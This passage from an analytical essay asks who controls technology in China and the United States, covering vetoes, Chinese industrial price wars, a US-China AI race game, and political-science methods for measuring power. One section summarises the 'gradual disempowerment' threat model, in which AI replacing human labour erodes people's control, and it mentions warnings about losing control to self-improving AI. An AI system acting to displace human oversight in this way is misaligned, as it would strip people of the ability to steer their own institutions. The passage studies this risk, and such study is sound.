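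Vetoes favour people who are organised, as the tariff refunds illustrate. The government owed importers $166 billion and had repaid more than $115 billion by August, but Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, found thousands still waiting, including small firms without the lawyers or paperwork of larger ones. Shoppers have no claim, although James cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that about 26 per cent of the 2025 tariff increase reached consumer prices. In a much worse case from American history, the veto held by slaveholders destroyed far more agency than it preserved. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the Constitution's emphasis on states' rights left the federal government unable to protect enslaved people, and later their descendants, from violence and domination.

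Defenders of dispersed power reply that people without power can organise too. In October a court allowed a single case to go forward on behalf of more than 330,000 importers. On a far larger scale, the civil rights movement won protections that the Constitution's design had failed to provide. Acemoglu, who argues for dispersed power, acknowledged to MIT News that liberty comes from people mobilising to defend it, not from checks and balances. Dispersed power therefore preserves agency only where enough people have the time to use it and can bear the risk.

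The most serious objection is that a public that can only refuse has very little agency. People who have a dozen ways to stop a railway may still be unable to get one built. Vetoes can even protect concentrated power. If Congress gives a power to the president and later wants it back, he can veto the bill that would return it. Lawfare notes that Gorsuch cited this "retrieval problem" as a reason for judges to be wary of finding that Congress has given power away.

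Milhaupt and Zhang concede that "excessive proceduralism" can hold back investment and the response to security threats. But a country can remove some vetoes without giving up elections or courts. The reviewer in The Sling points out that Franklin Roosevelt, whom he considers the greatest builder among American presidents, was a lawyer. Popper would have let a majority government act and then face the voters. The case for dispersed power is stronger if it doesn't defend every delay, but that version requires Americans to give up some of their power to obstruct.

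It also requires them to make some decisions together, which Hayek hoped to avoid where he could. He wanted to "dispense with the need of conscious control", and he admitted that people guided by prices usually do not know why they do what they do. They may each choose freely what to buy or build and still end up living with technology that none of them chose.

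## The case that no one is in charge in either country

Some writers think people have less control over technology than either of the previous arguments implies. Firms, regions and states all compete with their rivals, and any that turns down a faster or cheaper technology loses ground to one that accepts it. Officials and executives still give the orders, but competition leaves them no viable alternative to accepting the technology. If so, it makes little difference whether power is concentrated or dispersed.

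### Ellul, Winner and Land

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made an early version of this argument in a 1954 book, translated as *The Technological Society*. He used the word "technique" for any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, from a machine tool to a way of running an office. Once people can compare two methods by their results, he thought, they hardly have a choice, because anyone who keeps the worse one falls behind. He expected this under both capitalism and communism. The argument is strongest where people agree on which result is better, as engineers do about a turbine's output. It is weaker on questions such as whether a payment app should also lend money, because people want different things and somebody has to decide.

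In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examined the fear of runaway technology without assuming that machines have wills of their own. He pointed out that technologies need particular surroundings to work. Cars need roads and fuel, and once people have built their towns around cars, giving them up becomes very expensive. Organisations also adjust their goals to suit the equipment they already own, which Winner called reverse adaptation. On this account, people do make real decisions, but early on and often without noticing how much they are deciding.

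The most extreme version of this case comes from the British philosopher Nick Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. Land thinks that under capitalism, commerce and industry stimulate each other, so each round is bigger and faster than the last. In his view, people have less and less time to decide anything, and mankind is only the "temporary host" of the process. But he also defines capital as anything that can keep accelerating society. A Chinese planning ministry that builds factories fast enough would then count as capital too, so no evidence about who gives the orders could prove him wrong.

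### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes a more specific mechanism, in which people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover by machines. The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people's wishes fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
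2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They have explicit influence when they vote or choose what to buy. They have implicit influence because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some systems already reward results that are bad for people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
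5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for example, and then use the law to become wealthier.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

Implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Workers can strike, clerks can deliberately lose files, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Explicit influence depends on implicit influence more than it seems to. People whose labour nobody needs have less to spend as consumers, and a government that can fund itself with taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what wage earners think.

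Humanity could lose control to machines even if no one was ever in charge of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as having no central authority and no explicit objectives, so that control on that scale can only mean a collective ability to set and change goals. People could lose that ability through a long series of decisions, many of them reasonable on their own, to hand work to machines.

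### A state that never needed votes

Chinese citizens cannot vote the Party out, so most of their influence over the state is implicit and comes from the government's need for their taxes and work. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, even an autocrat needs people to staff the security forces. Those people can refuse an order or obey it slowly, like the foot-draggers Wang describes. If AI did Chinese citizens' jobs, they would lose most of their leverage. Americans would still have elections, though they might have less economic leverage to back up their votes.

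At first, however, this would put somebody more firmly in charge, because a leader who no longer needs soldiers' consent has gained power over everyone else. For nobody to be in charge, the leader would also have to depend on machines that he could not understand or could not safely switch off.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts roughly that. It argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because machines have no real loyalty and no fear of punishment, while the citizens they replace grow disaffected. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a more immediate problem. Police who use software to predict who will cause trouble have to set a threshold for acting on its predictions. If they set it low, they punish harmless people and provoke a backlash, and if they set it high, they miss real opponents. The article cites China as an example of a government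 that tightens control and then abruptly loosens it. Better software would reduce both kinds of error, so this problem may come to protect citizens less.

### The 2026 critique

The philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out politics. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers while their society slides towards catastrophe. But people have fought back in the past. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

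Jedlička also doubts that every country would lose control in the same way. The European Union's labour protections might soften the loss of jobs, and the Communist Party's control of the economy might let it hold AI back. Bequelin similarly attributes China's technological path to its own history and institutions rather than to universal forces.

The historical examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. Jedlička admits that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. The screenwriters won limits on AI because the studios needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. A strike would achieve much less if the employer could manage without the strikers.

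The hypothesis is also hard to test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and warns that people might not notice the small losses until they had already ceded authority. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it, so ten years without unrest would not show which view was right.

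### Involution in Chinese industry

Chinese industry provides evidence about competition that does not depend on predictions about AI. Involution, or *neijuan*, is the Chinese term for competition so intense that everyone works harder or cuts prices and nobody gains. Crédit Agricole's *China*, a briefing by the French bank, compares it to a theatre in which one person stands up to see better, until everyone else has to stand too and nobody has a better view.

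Carmakers are in this position. About 400 Chinese producers of electric vehicles have closed since 2018 and about 100 remain, according to Chen, in *China's Economic Involution*. Profit margins fell from 7.8 per cent in 2017 to 4.4 per cent in 2025. Only three electric-car brands made money in 2025, according to Sorensen's *China Says It Has Too Much Competition*. Firms keep cutting prices anyway, Chen explains, because a small producer that charged more would lose its customers at once, while a large one such as BYD hopes to outlast its rivals and raise prices later. BYD also saves cash by making suppliers wait up to 270 days for payment. *Growth without profits* (2026), a study of listed Chinese companies by the Brussels research institute Bruegel, found that firms had become more productive since 2020 but that their markups over costs had shrunk. Even companies that had not become more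 productive cut their prices, and a growing number of loss-making ones survive on bank support or subsidies.

Local officials keep many of these firms going. Xie (2025), in *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China*, traces this to how the Party manages careers. Regional officials have wide freedom in economic policy, but the leadership judges them partly against one another, so each wants a share of whichever industry it currently favours. In the first half of 2025, the agricultural province of Anhui imported as much chip-making equipment as Jiangsu, a manufacturing centre on the coast. Chen adds that the property slump deprived local governments of their main source of growth, so they subsidised factories instead. The extra goods pushed prices and incomes down, and households with less money bought even fewer of them.

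AI companies compete in the same way. In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, Lin (2026) puts their number at 5,100 and reports that more than thirty provincial governments fund rival champions. In May 2024 ByteDance, which created TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek announced a permanent 75 per cent cut on its newest model. Lin concludes that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. But the businesses that buy these models have benefited from the price war, so "nobody gains" is true at most of the sellers.

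Xi himself has complained about the duplication. In July 2025 he said that new projects were always in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked whether every province should be developing them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). Trivium China's *Keeping up with the provinces* (2026) reports that a year later all 31 provincial governments named AI as a priority in their new five-year plans, 28 named semiconductors and 27 named robotics. The national leadership had meanwhile called for faster progress towards technological self-reliance and for AI in every strategic industry. Provincial officials therefore had two conflicting instructions, and they were probably following the one they thought would help their careers rather than defying Xi.

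### Beijing's campaign against it

Since 2024 the government has passed laws against involution that ban unfair subsidies and sales below cost, and require companies to pay suppliers promptly. Caixin Global's *China intensifies war on toxic competition as economy suffers* (2025) reported little relief by July 2025, when factory prices had been falling for 33 months and industry was using 74 per cent of its capacity. Industrial profits rose just 0.6 per cent in 2025, after three years of decline, according to The Wire China's *China’s Involution Trap* (2026). PolicyCN's *uneven recovery marks China’s PV industry 'anti-involution' progress* describes a conference in December 2025 where solar industry leaders said the measures had steadied producers of polysilicon, the raw material for panels, but that recovery was uneven further along the supply chain.

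Officials enforced the rules more actively in 2026. At a government briefing in September, the market regulator's spokesman said officials had handled 29,000 cases of shoddy goods at illegally low prices by the end of August. That month the government also explained how to calculate whether a firm is selling below cost. An official of the national planning commission said the campaign was showing results but irrational competition was still prominent in some industries, according to Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026).

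Factory prices did recover, and in October they were 5.7 per cent higher than a year earlier (Xinhua's *China's PPI rises 5.7 pct in October* (2026)). The campaign explains little of this rise, because six industries linked to energy accounted for more than 80 per cent of that month's increase. Car prices merely stopped falling after three months of decline, as Xinhua's *China's PPI continues monthly rise on higher energy prices* (2026) reports. In November tensions in the Middle East eased and raw materials became cheaper. An official survey's index of factory prices then dropped from 51.7 to 46.3, according to Zhu (2026), in *11月制造业PMI微升，基础原材料价格快速下降* ("Manufacturing index edges up in November as prices of basic materials fall quickly"). A reading below 50 indicates that prices are falling.

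The results are weak partly because the government has less control over today's targets. Between 2015 and 2017 it cut excess capacity mainly at state-owned firms. Most of the targets now are private firms that make voluntary pledges and may break them when sales drop, as Zawya's *China's fight against price wars is an uphill battle* points out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees a deeper cause in a growth strategy that puts production ahead of household demand. It argues that while that strategy lasts, officials can relieve one industry only by shifting the excess into another.

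The leadership could change the strategy. Sorensen notes that household consumption is 40 per cent of China's GDP, against an average of 49 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, and blames policies that support industry at households' expense. But the same brutal competition has produced companies that make 76 per cent of the world's lithium-ion batteries and more than 60 per cent of its electric vehicles, and Xie thinks this gives Beijing little incentive to overhaul the system. No official planned the price wars, but the leadership sets the growth targets behind many of them and has decided that the targets are worth the waste. The price wars therefore show a failure of steering capacity more than a lack of anyone in charge. Officials had an easier job with the price war in food delivery, which growth targets did not cause. Alibaba and another online retailer, JD, started it by undercutting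 Meituan, which had dominated the business, and Chen says regulators only had to restrain a few large companies.

### Racing the rival country

China and the United States have no government above them that could stop them from competing, as Beijing can at least try to do with its provinces. Kulveit and colleagues draw on research by the political scientists Allan Dafoe and Morgan MacInnes, who argue that competition pushes states towards whatever makes them stronger, whether or not their people would have chosen it.

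Leaders in both countries talk as if this were true of AI. In April 2025 Xi stressed to the Politburo the importance of achieving superiority in AI, but also asked for laws and monitoring of its risks (CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025)). Abiri (2025) collects American examples in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI told the US government that the Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the measure never became law.

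The fear is strongest about AI that can improve itself without human help, because the first company or country to build it might gain a lead that nobody could close. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said it was getting closer to such a system and called for "the option" of a temporary global pause because of the danger of losing control. The following week it released its powerful Mythos model to the public. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, notes that some people dismissed the warning as marketing. But a company willing to pause only if its rivals did would also warn of the danger and keep releasing models.

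To illustrate this reasoning with a simple game, suppose each government can either restrain its AI industry or race, and each scores the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). China's score comes first in each cell.

| | United States restrains | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **China races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the United States restrains its industry, China scores 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If the United States races, China scores 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for China either way, and the same is true for the United States. Each government therefore makes a free and sensible choice to race, and both score 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by holding back together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

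Abiri in effect disputes the 4. He argues that a lead in AI is soon lost, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, while the dangers of scrapping safety rules remain. Suppose, then, that racing against a restrained rival is worth only 2.5. If p is the probability that the other country will hold back, restraint is the better choice when

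3p + 1(1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p)

which is true when p is greater than two-thirds. Competition no longer forces either country to race, but each needs to be fairly sure of the other. Abiri's figures are from 2025, and Wang has since reported that the American lead in computing power is growing, so the value of getting ahead is still in dispute.

Even with the original scores, restraint can pay if the two countries expect to face the same choice again and again. Suppose that once either one cheats, both race from then on. The cheat gains 1 point in the first round, by scoring 4 instead of 3, and loses 1 point in every later round, by scoring 2 instead of 3. If δ is the probability that each round will be followed by another, cheating does not pay when

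δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

or in other words when δ is at least one half. Governments that expect the first self-improving AI to settle the contest for good will think δ is much lower. Their belief in a decisive lead may therefore do more to keep them racing than the technology does.

### Pressure is not compulsion

The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, compares a new technology to an open door that somebody has to decide to walk through. Competition increases the disadvantage of refusing a technology, but governments sometimes accept that disadvantage, as China has by restricting its laboratories' purchases of Nvidia chips. Companies can also stop when a government insists. Trivium China reported that in July 2026 Alibaba and ByteDance were taking AI agent features offline until they could work out how to comply with new rules on humanlike AI.

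Rival states have also agreed to limit weapons that each had reasons to want. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defences against ballistic missiles. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them while each side inspected the other. Neither agreement is still in force, because the United States left the first in 2002 and the second in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking the second.

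Agreements work less well when cheating is easy to hide. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, then secretly ran an enormous programme to develop them in laboratories that could pass for civilian ones. Verifying a limit on AI would probably be harder than counting missiles but easier than detecting biological weapons. Software is easy to hide, but the largest models need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and a rival government can find those.

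## How to find out who is in charge of a large state

People who think China's leaders are in command usually point to orders that worked, such as the halt to Ant's share sale. Those who think power is dispersed cite lawsuits that citizens can win, and those who think nobody is in charge cite price wars that no official wanted. Each kind of evidence leaves out some forms of power. Political scientists argued for much of the twentieth century about how to detect power. They mostly studied American cities, but most of their methods also work on a large state.

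### Offices and reputations

The first people to consider are those who hold the highest offices, since they sign the orders and control the staff. But some people have power without an office. Deng Xiaoping gave up his last official post in 1990, and two years later he toured southern China and revived market reforms that other leaders had slowed. Some offices also have less power than their formal rank suggests. China's constitution calls the National People's Congress the highest organ of state power, but the Party draws up the lists of candidates for it.

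In the early 1950s the sociologist Floyd Hunter tried to find out who held power in Atlanta, whether or not they held office, by asking well-informed residents who the most influential people were. Domhoff's *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* reports that Hunter concluded a handful of business leaders dominated the city. This method could have revealed Deng's power. But informants may repeat gossip, and asking them who runs the city invites them to name a ruling group even if there isn't one.

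Outsiders who study China's leadership often have little to go on besides who stands near Xi and whose former colleagues win promotion. As Hope and colleagues warned, these outsiders have a poor record. A reputation for power can also give a man some of that power, because officials who believe Xi listens to him will probably do what he asks.

### Who wins decisions

The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as the ability to get people to do something they would not otherwise do. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he therefore studied who got their way in decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He judged people influential if they got their own proposals adopted or blocked other people's. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl found that the most influential people differed from one issue to the next, so no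 single group ran the city.

Readers who doubt Dahl can re-examine the decisions he studied. The sociologist William Domhoff did this in *Who Really Rules?* and argued from newly discovered documents that Dahl was wrong about New Haven. Researchers disagree this much about an American city whose leaders gave interviews, so they should be cautious about China, where the Politburo does not publish its minutes.

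Dahl's approach also discourages sweeping answers about who is in charge. The people who decide which chips Chinese laboratories can buy may not be the same people who decide how much a city borrows, and a victory over one payment company is weak evidence about who makes either decision.

### What never comes up for decision

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that Dahl could observe only the proposals that people put forward. Somebody who can keep a proposal from coming up may be more powerful than somebody who defeats it in a vote. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) calls keeping a proposal from coming up "nondecision-making". A committee chairman in Congress does this by never scheduling a hearing on a bill, and a Chinese censor does it by deleting a complaint before it spreads.

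"Decisions and Nondecisions" (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defines power strictly. If an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt, and the man stops because he is afraid of being shot, the sentry has exercised power over him. If the man stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun made no difference and the sentry has exercised no power. If he rushes the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force because his power failed. Similarly, when a Chinese company builds what the Party has asked for, an outsider who sees only that it complied can't tell whether its managers feared punishment or expected the product to sell.

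Obedience can also mislead because people adjust their behavior to the reactions they expect, which the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept may see them all pass without having power over Congress. Chinese leaders may likewise look more powerful than they are if they avoid orders that provinces would resist. Observers may also underestimate these leaders' power, because a founder who fears the regulators may drop a plan without any official having to act.

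Researchers can study why something did not happen by comparing similar places. Matthew Crenson asked why Gary, Indiana, took until 1962 to act on air pollution when neighbouring East Chicago had acted in 1949. Gary depended on one steel company, and local politicians knew how much, so the company hardly needed to campaign. Steven Lukes later treated the case as an example of domination, but Baldwin points out that Lukes assumed cleaner air would not lead to job losses. If it would have, the steelworkers may themselves have reluctantly chosen to accept the pollution to keep their jobs.

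*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes Bachrach and Baratz for using one term both for covert control and for a general bias in how a community works. The difference matters for the argument that nobody is in charge. An official who secretly buries an issue is in control, but if the issue never comes up because everyone takes the local industry for granted, it is much harder to say who is in control.

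### What people want

In 1974 Lukes argued that the most effective form of power may prevent complaints from arising by shaping what people want. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, give an American example. Republicans often presented the repeal of the tax on large inheritances as a way to help small farmers, although farms made up only a tiny part of the property taxed. A farmer who voted for repeal and got it may have wanted it mainly because of other people's influence.

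To show this kind of power, a researcher has to work out what people would have wanted without the persuasion, which is very hard. Most Chinese respondents in the Stanford survey that Wang cites were optimistic about AI. They may have found it useful, or they may have seen little criticism of it in a censored press, and the survey cannot separate the two. Without independent evidence, such as a comparison with similar people who had freer access to news, a critic can dismiss any opinion he dislikes as the product of manipulation.

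Baldwin thinks Dahl's critics treated him unfairly. Dahl used six measures of influence in New Haven, and Bachrach and Baratz attacked one of them. He also wrote about political myths and shared beliefs. Lukes conceded in 2005 that domination is only one kind of power and that people have several interests, which may conflict. Still, the critics were right that a list of winners and losers is incomplete if nobody asks how the issues and preferences arose.

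### One hundred decisions

Even a complete list of decisions can mislead if the people involved mostly agree. Suppose a country makes 100 decisions about technology in a year, its leader and its investors want the same result in 90 of them, and both get what they want whenever they agree. The leader gets his way 100 times if he wins all ten disputes, and 90 times if the investors win them all. An observer who counted only how often the leader got his way would think him powerful in both cases.

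Let a be the share of decisions on which the two agree, and w the share of disputes that the leader wins. He then gets his way in this share of all decisions:

a + (1 − a)w

If a is 0.9, the answer is between 0.9 and 1 for any w. To find w, the observer has to ignore the 90 agreements and look only at the other ten decisions.

Ten disputes is a small sample. If the leader and the investors each had an even chance of winning each dispute, one of them would still win at least seven of the ten about a third of the time. The disputes may also differ in importance, and a leader who loses nine small ones but wins a large one may still be satisfied with the outcome.

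Lukes and Haglund discuss two terms from the philosopher Brian Barry. "Luck" is the chance of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" is how much trying adds to that chance. If a leader wins all ten disputes but would have won nine of them without trying, his luck is 0.9 and his decisiveness is 0.1. He could still be powerful, because Barry measured power by how much opposition a person could overcome, and this leader might have won 50 disputes if there had been 50.

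Jack Ma's career suggests that he was more lucky, in Barry's sense, than powerful. For years he and Chinese officials both wanted payment apps to grow quickly, and he prospered. When the officials changed their minds, he could not stop them.

The political scientist Keith Dowding extended the idea to capitalists in general, calling them "systematically lucky" because society is arranged so that they often get what they want without acting. Lukes and Haglund reply that such a regular pattern is no accident. Elected politicians need a healthy economy, so they have to consider how investors will react, and investors can constrain them just by going about their business. Some of the 90 agreements may therefore result from investors' power. Lukes and Haglund add that Scandinavian countries distribute income and welfare quite differently from other capitalist countries, so how much power investors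 have is partly a political choice.

Their objection applies to China too. A local official whose budget depends on selling land will often agree with property developers, so they may never have to ask him for anything. Studying the ten disputes is the right way to find out who prevails, but it leaves the 90 agreements unexplained.

### Rich and middle-income Americans

The example is close to what researchers have found in the United States. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 proposed changes in national policy that surveys had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They estimated how people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile felt about each change. They also scored how many powerful interest groups supported or opposed it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

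They then estimated the effect of each group's wishes while holding the others' constant. The chance that a policy was adopted stayed at about 30 per cent whether few or many middle-income Americans favoured it. When support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, the chance rose from 18 to 45 per cent. Interest groups had a similarly large effect. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but only because richer people want them too.

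*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, uses the same data to examine the questions on which the two income groups disagreed. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or 89.6 per cent.

| | Rich majority in favour | Rich majority against |
|---|---|---|
| **Middle-income majority in favour** | 978 | 78 |
| **Middle-income majority against** | 107 | 616 |

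The rich won 98 of the 185 disputes with middle-income Americans, or 53 per cent, a margin that chance could easily explain. The rich did have some advantage in getting new policies adopted. The government adopted 37 per cent of the changes that the rich favoured and the middle did not, compared with 26 per cent of those that the middle favoured and the rich did not. It adopted less than a fifth of the changes that only poor Americans supported.

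The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Gilens and Page used the strength of support, so their result also draws on questions where, say, 80 per cent of the rich and 60 per cent of the middle were in favour. Branham and colleagues counted only questions where majorities of the two groups took opposite sides. They think the first method is hard to apply because the two groups' opinions rise and fall together too closely for a statistical model to separate them easily. Their own method avoids that problem by discarding nine-tenths of the evidence. It shows more directly who wins a dispute, and its results give little support to the claim that the rich nearly always win.

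Their figures also show that both groups often lose. When majorities of the rich and the middle both wanted a change, they got it only 39 per cent of the time, and when both opposed a change, the government made it anyway 23 per cent of the time. Overall, they got what they wanted on 54 per cent of the questions where they agreed, hardly better than the rich did in disputes. So the worked example's assumption that people who agree get their way is far from true of the United States. The many opportunities to block a law probably explain much of this, and because of them, "neither of them" has to be a possible answer to the question of who prevails.

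Researchers also disagree about how much influence money has. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, examined 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and found that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent. *Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact of Wealth*, however, reports that the wealthy's share of political donations has grown nearly fivefold, and that politicians who receive more of their money are more likely to vote in their interests.

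The donors in that last study may be much richer than the "rich" in the survey data. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which is probably closer to the combined pay of two experienced nurses than to the income of a platform company's founder. Polling firms also ask mainly about well-known public issues, so they had no reason to ask whether Google should pay Apple to be the default search engine. A large share of decisions about technology are of that kind.

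### Subordinates and rival ministries

A leader can win every dispute at the top and still depend on other people to carry out the decisions. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The leader is the principal, and the agents are subordinates who know more about the work and want other things. For example, a Chinese mayor knows better than a minister in Beijing whether a new chip factory has any customers, and he may want the factory even if it has none because it will help his career. The minister can send inspectors or reward good results, but inspectors are expensive and the mayor will learn to report the results that are rewarded.

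Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied Chinese energy policy in the 1980s, including the plans for the Three Gorges dam. They found that ministries and provinces had the same rank, so neither could give the other orders. Officials who wanted to build something large had to bargain until enough of the others agreed, and the project changed as they bargained. Scholars call this pattern fragmented authoritarianism because formal power is centralised but ministries and local governments reshape policy through bargaining.

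Xi has centralised a good deal since then, but some of the fragmentation has survived. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes how three agencies shared the enforcement of competition law until 2018. The government then gave the job to a single regulator, but rivalries within it have continued to divide its authority. Local governments and technology companies also help to make and enforce the rules.

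Yukyung Yeo, who reviewed the book for the journal Pacific Affairs, accepts most of this but questions Zhang's view that China's internet regulator lacks capacity. The regulator has less money and experience than older ministries, but it is unusually close to the Party leadership. It would therefore rank low or high in power depending on whether we measured budgets or connections.

Fragmentation makes a published order harder to interpret. The order may be the leadership's final decision, or it may be an opening position that ministries and provinces will change. The only way to find out is to check later what people and firms are doing.

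### A request to 2,103 county governments

Researchers can run experiments on Chinese politics, even though secrecy makes it hard to observe. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, posted a request for help on the official web forums of 2,103 Chinese counties. They posed as a man who wanted help getting *dibao*, a cash benefit for poor households. He and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was sick, and his son was at school.

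The researchers randomly assigned each county one of four versions of the message. One contained only the request. In another, the man hinted that he and others in his position would work out what they could do together. In a third, he warned that he would have to report the problem to higher officials, and in the last he mentioned that he was a loyal, long-standing Party member.

| Version of the request | Share of counties that replied |
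|---|---|
| Request only | 32% |
| Hint of collective action | About 42% |
| Threat to tell higher officials | About 40% |
| Claim of loyalty to the Party | About 36%, a rise that could be due to chance |

Because the assignment was random, the threats almost certainly caused most of the increase. The hint of collective action also made officials more willing to reply publicly, while the threat to tell their superiors did not clearly do so. The effect of threatening to tell superiors is relevant to the principal-agent problem. National leaders cannot watch every county, but they can let citizens complain about local officials, who evidently take that possibility seriously.

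The experiment's findings are limited. More than half the counties did not reply even to a threat, and a reply does not mean the man would have received benefits. He also asked for something that national policy already provided, so Chen and colleagues did not test whether officials would listen to someone who wanted to change the policy itself.

The Chinese experiment's ten-point increase and Gilens and Page's near-zero effect therefore don't show that Chinese citizens have more influence than Americans. A fair comparison would need either a similar letter sent to American county welfare offices or hundreds of honest Chinese opinion polls on national policy, including policies that the leadership opposes. The Chinese experiment does have the advantage that it can show what caused officials to respond, whereas Gilens and Page had to infer influence from a statistical pattern that other researchers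 interpret differently.

### From a complaint to a correction

Human agency over technology includes the ability to change course later, which none of these methods was designed to detect. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, suggests following an individual complaint from start to finish. Somebody has to record evidence that a technology is causing a problem and get it to an authority with the power to act. The authority must then give a reasoned answer that others can review, and must have the practical means to act on that answer.

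Tran imagines two hospitals that have bought AI systems. In one, a committee has the power to suspend the system, but the hospital cannot work safely without it. In the other, staff could easily switch systems, but nobody has a duty to consider their complaints. In practice, neither hospital can change course. The first needs a fallback and the second needs someone with the authority and duty to decide, so a reform that helped one would not help the other.

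A visible change of course is only limited evidence that a government is in control of a system. It may drop a supplier because the price went up, having learned nothing from people's complaints. It may also review a complaint properly, keep the system and remain in control of it. Tran therefore wants records that connect the complaint to the decision, and treats them as stronger evidence than a law that gives some body the power to act or signs that the body is operating.

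By this standard, there is little good evidence about either country. The studies Tran reviewed describe American investment and legislation well but cover people's access to remedies unevenly. The studies on China describe plans and official mandates more fully than the outcomes of individual complaints. Tran treats these gaps as leaving the question open, which is fairer than assuming that corrections never happen. The review used 72 sources with an emphasis on English, so Chinese-language records might fill some of the gaps.

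### The five questions of control

Together these methods suggest five questions to ask about anyone who appears to control a technology or a market.

1. Can this actor stop or redirect the thing? An office may confer the authority, but the actor also needs the means, as Tran's first hospital shows.
2. Who prevails when actors disagree? Cases in which everyone wanted the same result don't help to answer this.
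3. Does the result last? Subordinates may wear an order down, and the losers may find another way to get what they wanted.
4. Could the actor have afforded to choose otherwise? Somebody who would lose his job or his company by refusing has less control than his title implies.
5. Who can remove or overrule the actor? If somebody can, the actor may be following that person's wishes without needing to hear them.

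The evidence for an answer depends on how much a state lets outsiders see.

| Question | Evidence in an open state | Evidence in a secretive state |
|---|---|---|
| Can this actor stop or redirect the thing? | Laws, budgets and court orders, with a case in which the actor used the power | Stock exchange notices, company filings, products that suddenly disappear |
| Who prevails when actors disagree? | Recorded votes, lawsuits, lobbying disclosures | Draft rules compared with final ones, and what ministries or firms asked for beforehand |
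| Does the result last? | Audits, later court filings, investigative reporting | Satellite images, prices, other countries' trade figures, provincial plans |
| Could the actor have afforded to choose otherwise? | Company accounts, shareholder votes, what happened to rivals that refused | Accounts of firms listed abroad, careers of officials who refused |
| Who can remove or overrule the actor? | Elections, successful appeals, dismissals by company boards | Announced expulsions, unexplained absences, abrupt reversals of policy |

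To learn who prevailed in a secretive state, an observer needs to know what each side wanted before the decision, because afterwards everyone has a reason to claim they supported it. A company's prospectus or a ministry's draft from before the decision is therefore better evidence than a statement of support issued a week after the announcement.

We can judge whether an actor could have resisted pressure and survived by comparing it with others in the same position, much as Crenson did in his study of Gary. If one carmaker kept its prices up and survived, its rivals probably had more choice than they admit. If every carmaker that tried this went bankrupt, the rivals have a good excuse for cutting prices. The threat also has to be real to the people who face it. Wall Street's pressure was less of a threat to Google's founders, whose shares carried extra votes, than it would be to most executives.

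Evidence about removal is hardest to interpret for the top leader. The recent expulsions from the Central Committee show that the leadership can remove its members, but not whether anyone could remove Xi. Nobody has openly tried, which may mean that his colleagues can't, that they don't want to, or that he avoids decisions that would turn them against him.

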